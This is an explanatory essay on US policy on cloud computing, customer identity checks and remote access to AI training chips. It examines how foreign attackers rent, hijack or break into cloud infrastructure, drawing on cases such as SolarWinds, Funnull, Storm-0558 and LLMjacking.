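# Cyber-attacks, cloud computing and the case for restricting foreign access to AI training compute

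## Rented computing power and the security argument built on it

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over the internet. Customers pay for processing power, storage and network connections, and a provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure owns and maintains the machines. Foreign attackers have long rented American servers this way, and since 2021 the US government has been trying to make providers identify their foreign customers. The same providers rent out large clusters of specialised chips that developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and in 2023 the government added the concern that an attacker might rent one to build a model that helps with attacks. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted some foreign companies' access to such chips, partly because of this concern.

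### What the customer rents

The service at issue is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The White House's executive order *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) defines it as any product that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and on which the customer can run software of its own choosing, including the operating system. This choice of software distinguishes IaaS from services such as web-based email, where the provider decides what runs. The definition covers free trials, as well as both "virtual private servers", which are slices of a physical machine that several customers share, and "bare-metal" servers, where one customer has the whole machine.

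Opening a cloud account requires little information. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked the industry what providers collect from new customers, and *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) reports the answers. It is a proposed rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, and it shares its title with the order it would carry out. Commenters reported no uniform practice, but providers normally ask for an email address and a payment method. Neither establishes who the customer is, because anyone can create an email address and the name on a card need not be the user's.

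Many customers rent from a reseller, which rents capacity from a provider, and never deal with the provider themselves. The identity of the person using the server then appears only in the reseller's records, if the reseller keeps any. When the reseller is a foreign company, American investigators also have more difficulty obtaining those records through legal process. Nobody in government seems to know how large this market is. BIS estimated that about 25 companies sell IaaS directly in the United States. Its upper estimate, which adds American resellers, was 1,837. That figure is crude because it counts every telecommunications reseller in the country, and the bureau expected most of them to have nothing to do with cloud services. BIS offered no estimate for foreign resellers because only the providers hold that information.

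### One server and a training cluster

Training a large AI model requires far more computing power than running a website, a company database or an attacker's relay, each of which needs only one or a few ordinary servers.

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output for a given input. Training sets those weights. Software runs data through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this a vast number of times. Inference is running the trained model. Training is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second.

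President Biden's executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives a sense of the scale. It set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for large models and specified a cluster with all its machines in one data centre, links between them faster than 100 gigabits per second, and a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that peak, training would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or just under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their peak, so weeks or months would be more realistic. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the cluster would need about 100,000 of them. A small virtual server with two processor cores performs something like 10¹¹ operations per second and would need around 30 million years for the same training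 run.

The speed of the links matters because the chips have to work as one machine. Each holds part of the model or handles part of the data, and they exchange results throughout the run. The same number of chips spread across many unconnected accounts would be far less useful. A provider can therefore easily tell the two customers apart, because one pays a small monthly bill by card and the other takes up a large part of a data centre.

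Inference needs much less hardware than training. A small model runs on a single chip and a large one on a few linked servers, though serving many users at once takes more. This difference matters for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights and anyone can download and run them, on a rented machine or their own, without having carried out the expensive training run.

### The argument in four premises

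Set out in steps, the security argument runs as follows.

1. Foreign attackers use US cloud services.
2. The same services rent out enough computing power to train large AI models.
3. Such models materially help attackers.
4. Identifying or excluding some foreign customers would therefore reduce the threat.

The government itself has linked attacks from rented servers to the training of large AI models. In the background section of its January 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security said attackers had already used rented American servers to steal intellectual property and sensitive data, spy, and target critical infrastructure. It added that they quickly move to replacement servers afterwards and that foreign resellers make them harder to identify. The Bureau ended the same paragraph by saying that attackers abroad could rent computing power on a large scale to train large models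 that help with their operations or automate parts of them. In the next paragraph, which begins "To address these threats", it described identity checks on foreign customers and reports to the government when a foreign customer trains a large model that could be used in cyber-attacks.

BIS wrote that attackers "have utilized" rented servers, but it described only what they "could" do with training. It cited no case of an attacker renting a cluster and training a model on it, though it reported "considerable concern" about who the customers for training runs are. That concern is a legitimate reason to ask for information, since a government that cannot see who rents clusters can hardly be expected to produce cases. But all the documented harm falls under premise 1.

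The 2023 order also settled part of premise 3 by definition, using size as a proxy for capability. Until the Secretary of Commerce set better criteria, a model would count as having potential capabilities for malicious cyber activity if its training passed the 10²⁶ threshold on a cluster of the kind described above. BIS later proposed a definition that names actual uses, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access), vulnerability discovery and denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unavailable by exhausting its capacity. A model would still have to meet technical conditions, which BIS expected might include an amount of computing power. Whether models above some size do help with those tasks, and by how much, is an empirical question.

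There is also a gap between premise 3 and premise 4. Even if AI models help attackers a great deal, restricting training clusters would reduce the threat only if attackers would otherwise train their own models on rented American hardware. They might simply use a model that somebody else has trained. In testimony for a House hearing in June 2026, Google (2026) reported that criminals had used an AI model to help find and weaponise a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw unknown to the vendor, but also that adversaries do not need breakthrough models. The zero-day case supports premise 3 but does not show that the criminals needed a training cluster.

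### Three things called "the cloud"

Part of the difficulty in judging the argument is that "the cloud" stands for three different things in it.

One way to misuse rented computing power is to launch attacks from it. In 2021, the White House was concerned that foreign actors were renting American servers, carrying out operations from them, and then switching to other servers and destroying the evidence before investigators could get a legal order. An attacker of this kind is a customer of the cloud provider, targets somebody else, and may need very little computing power.

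Attackers can also target the cloud itself, by breaking into a provider's systems or the accounts of companies that store data there. They need not be customers, and checking the identity of new customers does not stop someone from entering an existing account with a stolen password. US law uses one term, "malicious cyber-enabled activities", for both attacks launched from cloud servers and attacks against them. The term covers any unauthorised act intended to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems.

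Lastly, customers can use the cloud to train models. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the Singapore company Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing power from chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. For a Senate bill on remote access, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) used the similar example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips overseas. Such a customer uses the rented machines to train a model rather than to launch attacks, and it can copy the resulting weights and run them elsewhere.

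Attacks launched from rented servers, break-ins at cloud providers and foreign companies' use of rented chips to train AI models are separate issues, and evidence about one does not establish another. Attacks from rented servers are common, but however many there are, they do not show that attackers rent AI clusters. A break-in at a provider may be a very good reason to improve its security without being a reason to check new customers' identities. A Chinese company that trains a large model on rented chips may be doing something Washington wants to prevent, without any connection to hacking.

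In January 2026 the House of Representatives took up a bill to extend US export controls to remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network without taking delivery of them. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Lawler warned that the Chinese Communist Party can reach American technology through the cloud and use it for "malicious purposes". Representative Michael Baumgartner listed training models for "automated cyber attacks" among the risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, surveillance and access to tools for offensive cyber operations.

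Representative Bill Huizenga made a different argument: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." His argument depends on whether the existing ban on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies is sound, and needs no claim about cyber-attacks. Renting those companies the same chips would undermine a sound ban, whatever they train, but any reason the ban is unsound would also apply to a ban on renting. A 2024 version of the bill named training a model for "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" as one of the dangers of remote access. The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed in 2026, contains no such list and lets the Secretary of Commerce decide what poses a serious risk.

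The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on both arguments when it restricted remote access by regulation later that year. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and lists cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption among the examples of what advanced models could support, along with more effective weapons, algorithmic theft and disinformation. The rule could therefore be justified even if premise 3 turned out to be weak, so support for the rule is not in itself support for the claim about cyber-attacks.

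### Timeline of US measures

The older measures rest on a declared national emergency, and the newer ones, from 2025 on, rest on export-control law. President Obama's order *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2015) declared the emergency over foreign cyber-attacks and froze the American assets of those responsible. It mentions neither cloud services nor AI, but a declared emergency gives the president wide powers over transactions with foreigners, and Presidents Trump and Biden both used this one as a basis for measures covering cloud providers. In a letter to Congress on the day of his AI order, President Biden presented the reports on foreign training runs as a response to the "continuing national emergency" and to new technology, so the White House was treating AI training as part of the cyber-attack problem in law as well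 as in rhetoric. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists Biden's AI order as rescinded.

- 1 April 2015: President Obama declares the cyber emergency in Executive Order 13694.
- 19 January 2021: President Trump signs Executive Order 13984, on identity checks for foreign cloud customers.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which adds reports on foreign training runs.
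- 29 January 2024: BIS proposes a rule to carry out the cloud provisions of both orders.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that it never enforces.
- 12 January 2026: The House passes the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, in the count of the Congressional Record (2026).
- 19 November 2026: The BIS rule on remote access takes effect, the date given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

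## How attackers rent, use and abandon cloud servers

There is strong evidence for the first premise, that foreign attackers use American cloud services, but whether identity checks would help depends on how attackers get their servers. The checks apply mainly when somebody opens an account. An attacker can give a false name, let somebody else open the account, or do without one.

### From sign-up to deletion

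The simplest way to get a server is to sign up with a new email address and a payment card, which may be stolen. An attacker can also rent from a reseller or take over someone else's account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen cloud credentials, often for dormant accounts, whose owners are presumably slow to notice the intrusion. Layers of resellers make attackers even harder to hold to account.

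Once the server is running, it often works as a relay. The attacker connects to it from abroad, perhaps through other relays, and the traffic that reaches the victim carries the server's internet (IP) address instead of the attacker's. The same machine can also be a command-and-control server, which malicious software on the victim's computer contacts at intervals to collect instructions or more software and to report back. The infected computer starts the connection because company networks usually block unexpected incoming connections but allow many outgoing ones. It can also upload stolen files to the rented server, where the attacker collects them. In the victim's logs, the upload looks like one of the thousands of transfers a normal company makes to American cloud services every day.

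When attackers have finished with a virtual server, they can delete it in minutes, and the provider will soon give its disk space and address to other customers. An investigator meanwhile has to learn the address from a victim, find out which provider owns it and obtain a legal order for the records. If the attacker rented the server through a reseller, the investigator has to start again with the reseller.

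Taking a server down faster does not necessarily stop attackers. Richard Hummel of the network security firm NETSCOUT considers the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) adept at cycling through new cloud accounts. He told the cybercrime news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that if the attackers lose a server they "will just spin up a new one", and that they may have done their damage within an hour.

### Why an American address helps

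Cloud servers are useful to attackers partly because traffic to them looks ordinary. A connection from an Ohio company to a server in Virginia attracts less attention than one to a little-known host in a country where the company has no business. Defenders can block the little-known host entirely, but Hummel pointed out that they cannot do this to a large cloud provider, where a single address may serve thousands of websites. Amazon disputes that cloud addresses pose a special problem, saying in a statement printed in *Infrastructure Laundering*, an investigation by the security firm Silent Push, that they are no harder to block than any other public address. That is true of the blocking itself, but a defender has to know the bad address first and may cut off legitimate sites along with it.

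The other advantage is legal. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, may by law collect intelligence only abroad, as an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2021) explained. General Paul Nakasone, who then led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March 2021 (*To Receive Testimony on United States Special Operations Command*, 2021). He said the problem was that "we can't see all of the dots", because his authority lies outside the country. The FBI and other civilian agencies are responsible for surveillance inside it. Foreign attackers, he said, can use an American internet service provider, act and take everything down "before a warrant can be issued". He also said that legal barriers and disincentives keep private companies from sharing information with the government, which makes it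 difficult for officials to understand the whole of an intrusion.

Nakasone told the senators that the limits on his agencies were right, and he did not ask for the power to watch domestic networks. He said the issue was "at the heart of our Fourth Amendment", which protects against unreasonable searches. The possible remedies he mentioned included laws on companies "understanding who their customers are".

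Nakasone's account is plausible, though it also suited agencies that had just missed two large intrusions, the SolarWinds campaign and the attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers. CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says* noted that both sets of attackers used American servers and that private companies discovered both intrusions. Customer records would solve only part of the problem he described, because they could shorten the search once an investigator has an address but would not let anyone see an attack in progress.

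### What Executive Order 13984 authorised

President Trump had ordered such records two months earlier, on his last full day in office, in *Executive Order 13984* (2021). The order's findings match the life cycle above, including the destroyed evidence and the foreign resellers.

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose a rule requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including those who sub-lease. Providers would have to keep, at a minimum:

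- the customer's name, address and national identification number
- the means and source of payment, down to card numbers or cryptocurrency wallet addresses
- an email address and telephone contact details
- the IP addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access.

The access records may be the most useful to an investigator, because even when a customer gives a false name, the IP address used to log in can reveal other servers administered from the same address. The Secretary could exempt providers, types of account or customers, for instance where a provider followed good practice in deterring abuse.

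The order also provided for "special measures", a term used in American anti-money-laundering law. The Secretary could ban or set conditions on accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of obtaining American cloud services for malicious activity, or of offering services that others used for it. The same measures could apply to a whole foreign jurisdiction if it had a significant number of such people. Before acting against a jurisdiction, the Secretary had to consider, among other things, whether it had a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, under which the two countries help each other gather evidence. The Secretary also had to weigh the harm to American providers and legitimate business, which would be considerable if the measure cut off a country.

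These duties and bans apply to American providers, their foreign branches and anyone who offers such services from within the United States. They do not cover foreign companies that rent out their own servers abroad, so an attacker could avoid them by renting from one of those companies.

The order addresses anonymity and does not mention AI, model training or amounts of computing power. But its definition of IaaS covers all rented processing, from a five-dollar server to a training cluster, which let the Biden administration later add reports on training runs to the same scheme. The 180-day deadline passed in July 2021, but the Commerce Department did not publish its proposed rule until January 2024.

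In presenting the order, National Security Advisor Robert O'Brien said that abuse of American IaaS had "played a role in every cyber incident during the last four years". This claim is hard to believe literally, and the White House statement gave no figures to support it. The statement did cite the SolarWinds campaign as an example, for which there is good evidence.

### SolarWinds: espionage from American servers

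Hackers inserted malicious code into updates for Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. The updates went to as many as 18,000 customers, and the hackers broke further into the networks of at least 200 of them, including US government agencies, according to *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Insurance Journal. SiliconANGLE (2021) cites New York Times reporting that the hackers broke into up to 250 networks and ran the intrusion from servers inside the United States. In April 2021, American intelligence agencies formally attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

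The security firm RiskIQ mapped the servers in more detail and found that those used in the first stage of the attack were all in the United States. Its analysts, quoted by the security news site Duo, thought the attackers had probably chosen them to avoid suspicion and to stay out of the NSA's view. This motive is inferred from the servers' locations, which fit it well.

RiskIQ also found 18 command servers that nobody had previously connected to the campaign. According to The Hacker News (2021), this increased the known number by 56%, which implies a rise from about 32 to about 50. In the cases already identified, the attackers had used a different server for each victim, so RiskIQ's director of threat intelligence told Zero Day (*Research Uncovers New Command Servers Used in SolarWinds Campaign*) that the 18 servers could well mean 18 more victims. Using separate servers also meant that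 publishing the address found by one victim would not protect the others.

Some of the hosting was foreign. A list of related servers in DomainTools' *Continuous Eruption* includes machines at Amazon, at the French company OVH and at M247 Europe. Duo also reports that some of the attackers' servers were spread around the world. The law did not stop the NSA from watching foreign servers, but private companies uncovered the campaign. The legal limits on watching domestic servers can therefore be only part of the reason the government missed it.

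An identity check would probably not have kept the SVR out, since intelligence services routinely use false identities. Records might have helped more once the campaign was discovered. RiskIQ found its 18 servers through patterns in the group's security certificates and published them about four months after the campaign became public. Payment and login records for one server might have led to some of the others sooner. The case also shows that a major espionage campaign can run on fifty ordinary servers, which have far less computing power than a training cluster.

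### Funnull: buying addresses for fraudsters

Funnull Technology, based in the Philippines, ran a content delivery network, which puts websites on servers in many places so that they load quickly. On 29 May 2025 the US Treasury froze the American assets of Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, a Chinese national. In *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, the department accuses Funnull of buying IP addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and selling them to criminals. Many of the criminals ran "pig butchering" scams, in which a stranger wins the victim's trust online and then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform.

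Treasury linked Funnull to most such websites reported to the FBI. American victims of these sites reported losing over $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each, which implies roughly 1,300 people. The real total is likely to be higher because many victims never report the crime. Tech Monitor reported that the FBI had connected Funnull's network to more than 332,000 domain names from January 2025 onwards. The FBI also saw hundreds of domains move to new addresses simultaneously.

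Silent Push had been following Funnull before the sanctions. It counted more than 1,200 addresses that Funnull had rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The providers took most of them down within a few weeks, sometimes days, and Funnull acquired more. In December 2024 the two American companies still accounted for nearly 40% of its addresses. But in a snapshot of 438 addresses from that month, only 20 were in the United States, and the vast majority were in Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore. The limits on the NSA therefore explain little about why Funnull used American providers. It seems to have wanted speed and the respectable appearance of a well-known provider.

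Sources disagree about how Funnull got the addresses, and the answer matters for policy. Treasury says Funnull purchased them. Amazon says the people behind the activity used "fraudulent methods" and never paid. Silent Push believes that Funnull relied on "account mules", who open or acquire accounts and pass on the addresses without revealing who they are acting for. If providers had to establish who their customers are, they could easily stop a company that buys 1,200 addresses under its own name, but they would find it much harder to stop hundreds of mules with a few addresses each.

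Silent Push identified the rented addresses without relying on names. Funnull directed its customers' websites to them through a handful of intermediate domains, so anyone who watched those domains could list the addresses. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the firm, was surprised that Amazon could report more than 1,200 takedowns without connecting them to one network. The firm conceded that providers would have had to know about the domains and build a system to watch them.

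Funnull looks like the kind of foreign reseller that the 2021 special measures were meant for. Treasury instead sanctioned it under the 2015 order, whose criteria President Biden had updated in *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025). The special measures could not begin until 180 days after the identity rule was final, and the Commerce Department had only proposed it.

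Publishing a sanctioned person's name does not ensure that providers stop serving him. After the sanctions, Silent Push warned in *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* that Western firms might still be serving Liu. An identity check does little unless the provider compares the result with a record such as a sanctions list.

### From abuse to identity checks

These cases show that anonymous rental is a real problem, but asking for identification would not necessarily solve it. Small-time criminals with stolen cards would also need stolen or forged identity documents, and some would give up or make a mistake. But a mule can pass the check with a genuine passport, and somebody who breaks into a dormant account may never face the check because the real owner has already passed it. An intelligence service can set up an American front company, and a rule about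 foreign customers would apply only once someone discovered that the company was a front.

The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), whose members come from industry, studied the question at the White House's request. In its report, *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), the committee wrote that identity checks at sign-up "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse, as quoted in The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure*. The committee's members had an interest in this answer, since companies like theirs would pay for the checks, but the objection about mules and stolen accounts is valid regardless of who raises it. The committee also thought that no single measure would be enough and recommended a central government strategy.

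### Attackers who do not rent

Some of the most serious attackers have little need for a cloud account. Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, broke into American communications, energy, transport and water systems. To hide where they were coming from, the hackers hijacked hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. Most were old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes how, in December 2023, the government obtained court permission to delete the malicious software from the routers remotely. The hackers could still infect a router again if its owner restarted it without taking further steps.

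A hijacked American router gives an attacker the same advantages as a rented American server, including a domestic address, and that address belongs to an innocent household or business. The attacker also signs no rental contract and makes no payment, so customer checks do not prevent this because there is no customer for a provider to identify.

Russian military intelligence also used hundreds of small office and home routers until a court-authorised operation disrupted the network in January 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*. Another Chinese state-sponsored network consisted of more than 200,000 consumer devices worldwide. By April 2026, a government advisory quoted in The Washington Times (2026) described Chinese use of such networks as strategic and "at scale". Attackers can also pay for similar cover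 from residential proxy services, which route customers' traffic through ordinary home connections, sometimes without the householder's knowledge.

Criminals can also rent servers from a "bulletproof" host, which ignores complaints. Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, served several ransomware groups, which lock up victims' data and demand payment. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reported that it kept serving a hack-for-hire business and a distributor of child sexual abuse material after police in Germany, Canada and Australia sent it notices. American authorities seized its main domain in October 2026. The research firm TRM Labs cautioned that the seizure disrupted the business but may not have ended it.

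Attackers also combine these methods. Stark Industries Solutions, a hosting company that appeared at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, concealed the source of attacks on Russia's enemies. Experts told KrebsOnSecurity that much of the malicious traffic crossing the company's network also passed through American clouds.

### The value of making it harder

Supporters of identity checks can accept nearly all of this and still want them. Checks that the SVR can evade would still stop many less skilled attackers, who are the majority. Each substitute also has drawbacks. Attackers who use routers have to find and infect them, and keep replacing the ones that drop out. Stolen accounts cost money and stop working when the owner or the provider notices. Bulletproof hosts are easier to block, as Silent Push points out, because a company that cuts one off loses little legitimate traffic. If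 checks pushed some criminals from the large clouds to such hosts, defenders could block them more easily, even if the number of criminals stayed the same.

A guide on bulletproof hosting from the FBI and partner agencies aims to move attackers in the opposite direction. The agencies hope that blocking bulletproof hosts will force criminals towards legitimate providers, who respond to complaints and takedown requests. The two policies conflict if the aim is to drive attackers to one particular place, but they are more compatible if the aim is to leave attackers no place that is both convenient and anonymous. That second aim requires legitimate providers to hold records that help identify them.

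Funnull's network survived the sanctions, according to Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026), with new front companies and mules who supplied accounts at Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. But it now used more than 175 randomly named intermediate domains, where nine stable ones had once been enough. In one cluster Silent Push examined, cloud addresses lasted only about a month, whereas some Amazon addresses had previously stayed in use for five or seven months. Many of the network's sites also began to turn away visitors from the United States, apparently to avoid investigators, while it expanded in Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian markets. Americans were better off, though partly because the network had turned to people elsewhere. Sanctions, takedowns and outside researchers achieved this without a general duty to identify customers, so it supports the argument for making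 attackers' work harder more than it supports identity checks in particular.

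## Break-ins at the cloud platform itself

A cloud provider holds the data of thousands of organisations, so a single break-in can expose many of them. For this reason, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), called cloud providers one of the country's most important critical infrastructure industries. Some intruders exploit the provider's mistakes or log in with a real customer's stolen credentials. Others could sign up as paying customers and then gain access to other customers' data. Rules on who may rent AI chips could keep out only intruders who sign up as customers.

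### How a cloud keeps its customers apart

Providers call each customer's separate area a tenant, and often use the same word for the customer. When two tenants share a physical machine, a virtual machine is the stronger of the two common barriers between them. A program called a hypervisor divides the processor time, memory and devices among customers, so each gets what looks like a whole computer with its own operating system. If the hypervisor has a serious flaw, one customer could take control of the physical machine and everything on it.

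Containers are lighter than virtual machines. Each one packages a program with the files it needs, but all the containers on a machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and hardware. AI services use containers heavily because they start quickly and waste little capacity. Sharing a kernel also gives attackers more shared code in which to look for flaws. An attacker who escapes from a container may become administrator of the host machine and can then reach the other containers on it.

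Neither barrier helps if the attacker can log in as somebody else. When a user signs in, the provider's identity service issues a token, a short piece of data that names the user and the tenant, expires after a set time and carries a digital signature made with a secret signing key. Services such as mail servers and databases then check the token instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who has the signing key can forge a token for any user it covers. A service that skips one of the checks may also accept a genuine token that was issued for use elsewhere.

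The provider also needs a management layer, the software that creates, configures and deletes customers' machines and databases. This software can act on every customer's resources, so a flaw in it can expose a whole service, whereas a container escape usually exposes one machine.

### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

In May 2023, hackers with ties to the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading email with forged tokens. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced its consumer keys by hand and stopped that year after a major outage linked to the procedure. It had no system to alert staff that an old key was still active.

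The key should have worked only for personal mail. But Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one shared list, and the software that checked tokens for business mail did not tell the two kinds of key apart. The hackers could therefore use the old key to open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

The hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims included the American ambassador to China and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department proposed identity checks for cloud customers seven months later.

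The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its staff had written an alert based on a log of mailbox access, which the department had only because it paid for a premium licence. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June 2023, corrected the faulty check and replaced other signing keys. The hackers almost immediately tried to get back in with phishing emails, which suggests the forged tokens had stopped working.

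Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, but nobody has established how the intruders got the key. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. Microsoft suspects a connection with an intrusion in 2021, when the same group entered its network through the compromised device of an engineer from a newly acquired firm.

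The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other large providers already had controls that could have blocked or detected it. The Board told the industry to manage keys better, provide basic security logs for free, and be more open about incidents and flaws. None of these recommendations concerns the identity of customers, which makes sense because the hackers appeared to Microsoft's systems as the officials whose mail they were reading. Rental records could have helped the investigation a little, because the group used outside hosting. The State Department found one more compromised account by analysing a virtual private server that the authorities had seized.

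### Flaws that any customer could have used

Two later flaws in Microsoft's cloud are more relevant to customer checks, because an attacker could have exploited either from an ordinary account.

The first flaw was in Entra ID, the service organisations use to manage their Microsoft log-ins. Dirk-jan Mollema, who found it, describes it in *One Token to rule them all* (2025). Microsoft's own services used an undocumented kind of token to act on a user's behalf when communicating with one another, and an old programming interface did not properly check which tenant such a token came from. A token from Mollema's test tenant therefore let him act as an administrator in almost any other organisation's tenant, probably excluding those in the separate national clouds. MITRE, which maintains the public register of software flaws, lists the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10.

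Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. The company found no sign of abuse in its internal data. Customers could not confirm this from their own logs, because an intruder who only read directory information would have left no trace there. An intruder who changed accounts would usually have left a trace, but it would have looked like the work of a legitimate administrator. According to Practical 365, the flaw had gone undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's programme to improve its security.

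The most serious platform flaw made public in 2026 was in the management layer of Azure Cosmos DB, a database service that Microsoft also uses for Entra ID, Teams and Copilot. *CosmosEscape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the service ran customers' queries as code in a restricted environment on shared machines. Wiz's researchers got out of this environment and found a signing key. The key could retrieve the password-like credential for any Cosmos DB account in any region, which gave full power to read and change the account's data. It also gave access to a directory of accounts, so an attacker could have looked up a particular organisation and gone straight to its databases, including those the customer had closed off from the public internet.

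Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours of the report in November 2025 but needed until July 2026 to replace the underlying design everywhere. It said it found no unauthorised activity in its access logs apart from the researchers' tests. Wiz has some interest in making the flaw sound alarming because its owner, Alphabet, competes with Microsoft through Google Cloud. But outside researchers quoted by Reuters in Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026) also considered it serious, although one cautioned that researchers find similar flaws in cloud services from time to time.

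The Cosmos DB flaw has no entry in the public register of security flaws, according to Expert Insights' *Cosmos DB Flaw Put Every Database On The Service At Risk*. Providers often leave out flaws that customers do not need to act on, which makes it hard for customers to judge how risky a cloud is. The Cyber Safety Review Board had criticised this practice two years earlier.

Much less is known about the year's most prominent actual break-in. In November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. The intrusion paused the transfer of applications to the platform and blocked updates, according to *Hackers breached the US Air Force’s Cloud One platform, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investigators had not publicly identified the hackers or established whether they took any data, according to *Hackers Breach U.S. Air Force Cloud One Platform*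 (Nightbridge, 2026). The case is further evidence that clouds are attractive targets, but it doesn't yet show who attacks them or how.

The Entra ID and Cosmos DB flaws are an argument for knowing who customers are. An attacker would have needed his own tenant or database, and might have hesitated to open one under his real name. But the cheapest account would have been enough, and so would a stolen one. Neither attack required AI chips. The repairs, by contrast, shut out every attacker within days, regardless of the name on the account.

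### Stolen accounts and stolen model access

Many attackers don't need a flaw in the platform because they already have a customer's password or key. In September 2026, Microsoft described an 18-hour intrusion in which attackers used compromised "service principals" (accounts for software rather than people). They deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026).

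A stolen account also gives thieves computing power that its owner pays for. Thieves have long used other people's cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. In a newer variant called LLMjacking, they send queries to a large language model (LLM) at the account owner's expense. Providers generally charge by the amount of text a model processes, so the bill can grow quickly. Brokers resell the stolen access, so thieves don't need to have a use for it themselves.

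*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) reports that at least nine companies offering tools and hosting for AI developers disclosed break-ins in October 2026. Three more had done so by early November. The intruders looked for stored credentials, particularly those that gave access to AI models. One of the companies, Zeabur, is closing down because of its break-in.

Read and McCarthy, who work at Wiz, traced the use of two corporate keys stolen in one of these incidents. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tested both with a request from a home internet address. For several days, a program used each key for only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to confirm that it still worked. Then one key was used to send about 800,000 requests in 30 hours to Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to models from many developers. About 90% of the requests succeeded,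 and three quarters of those went to Anthropic's Opus models.

The known bills are smaller than this volume might suggest. On social media, individual users whose access was stolen have reported charges of hundreds to thousands of dollars. A company could lose far more. If each successful request in the thirty-hour case cost five cents, the total would be about $36,000. The five-cent figure is only an assumption, and the actual cost would depend on the length of the text.

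As with any stolen account, identity checks would not have helped, but tighter limits on the key would have. Its owner had allowed it to send requests through data centres around the world, which spread the load so widely that Amazon's rate limits stopped only about 6% of the requests. A key that expires after a few hours is also less useful to a thief. The monitoring company Datadog includes long-lived credentials among the cloud risks that AI is making worse (Muncaster, 2026, *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year*).

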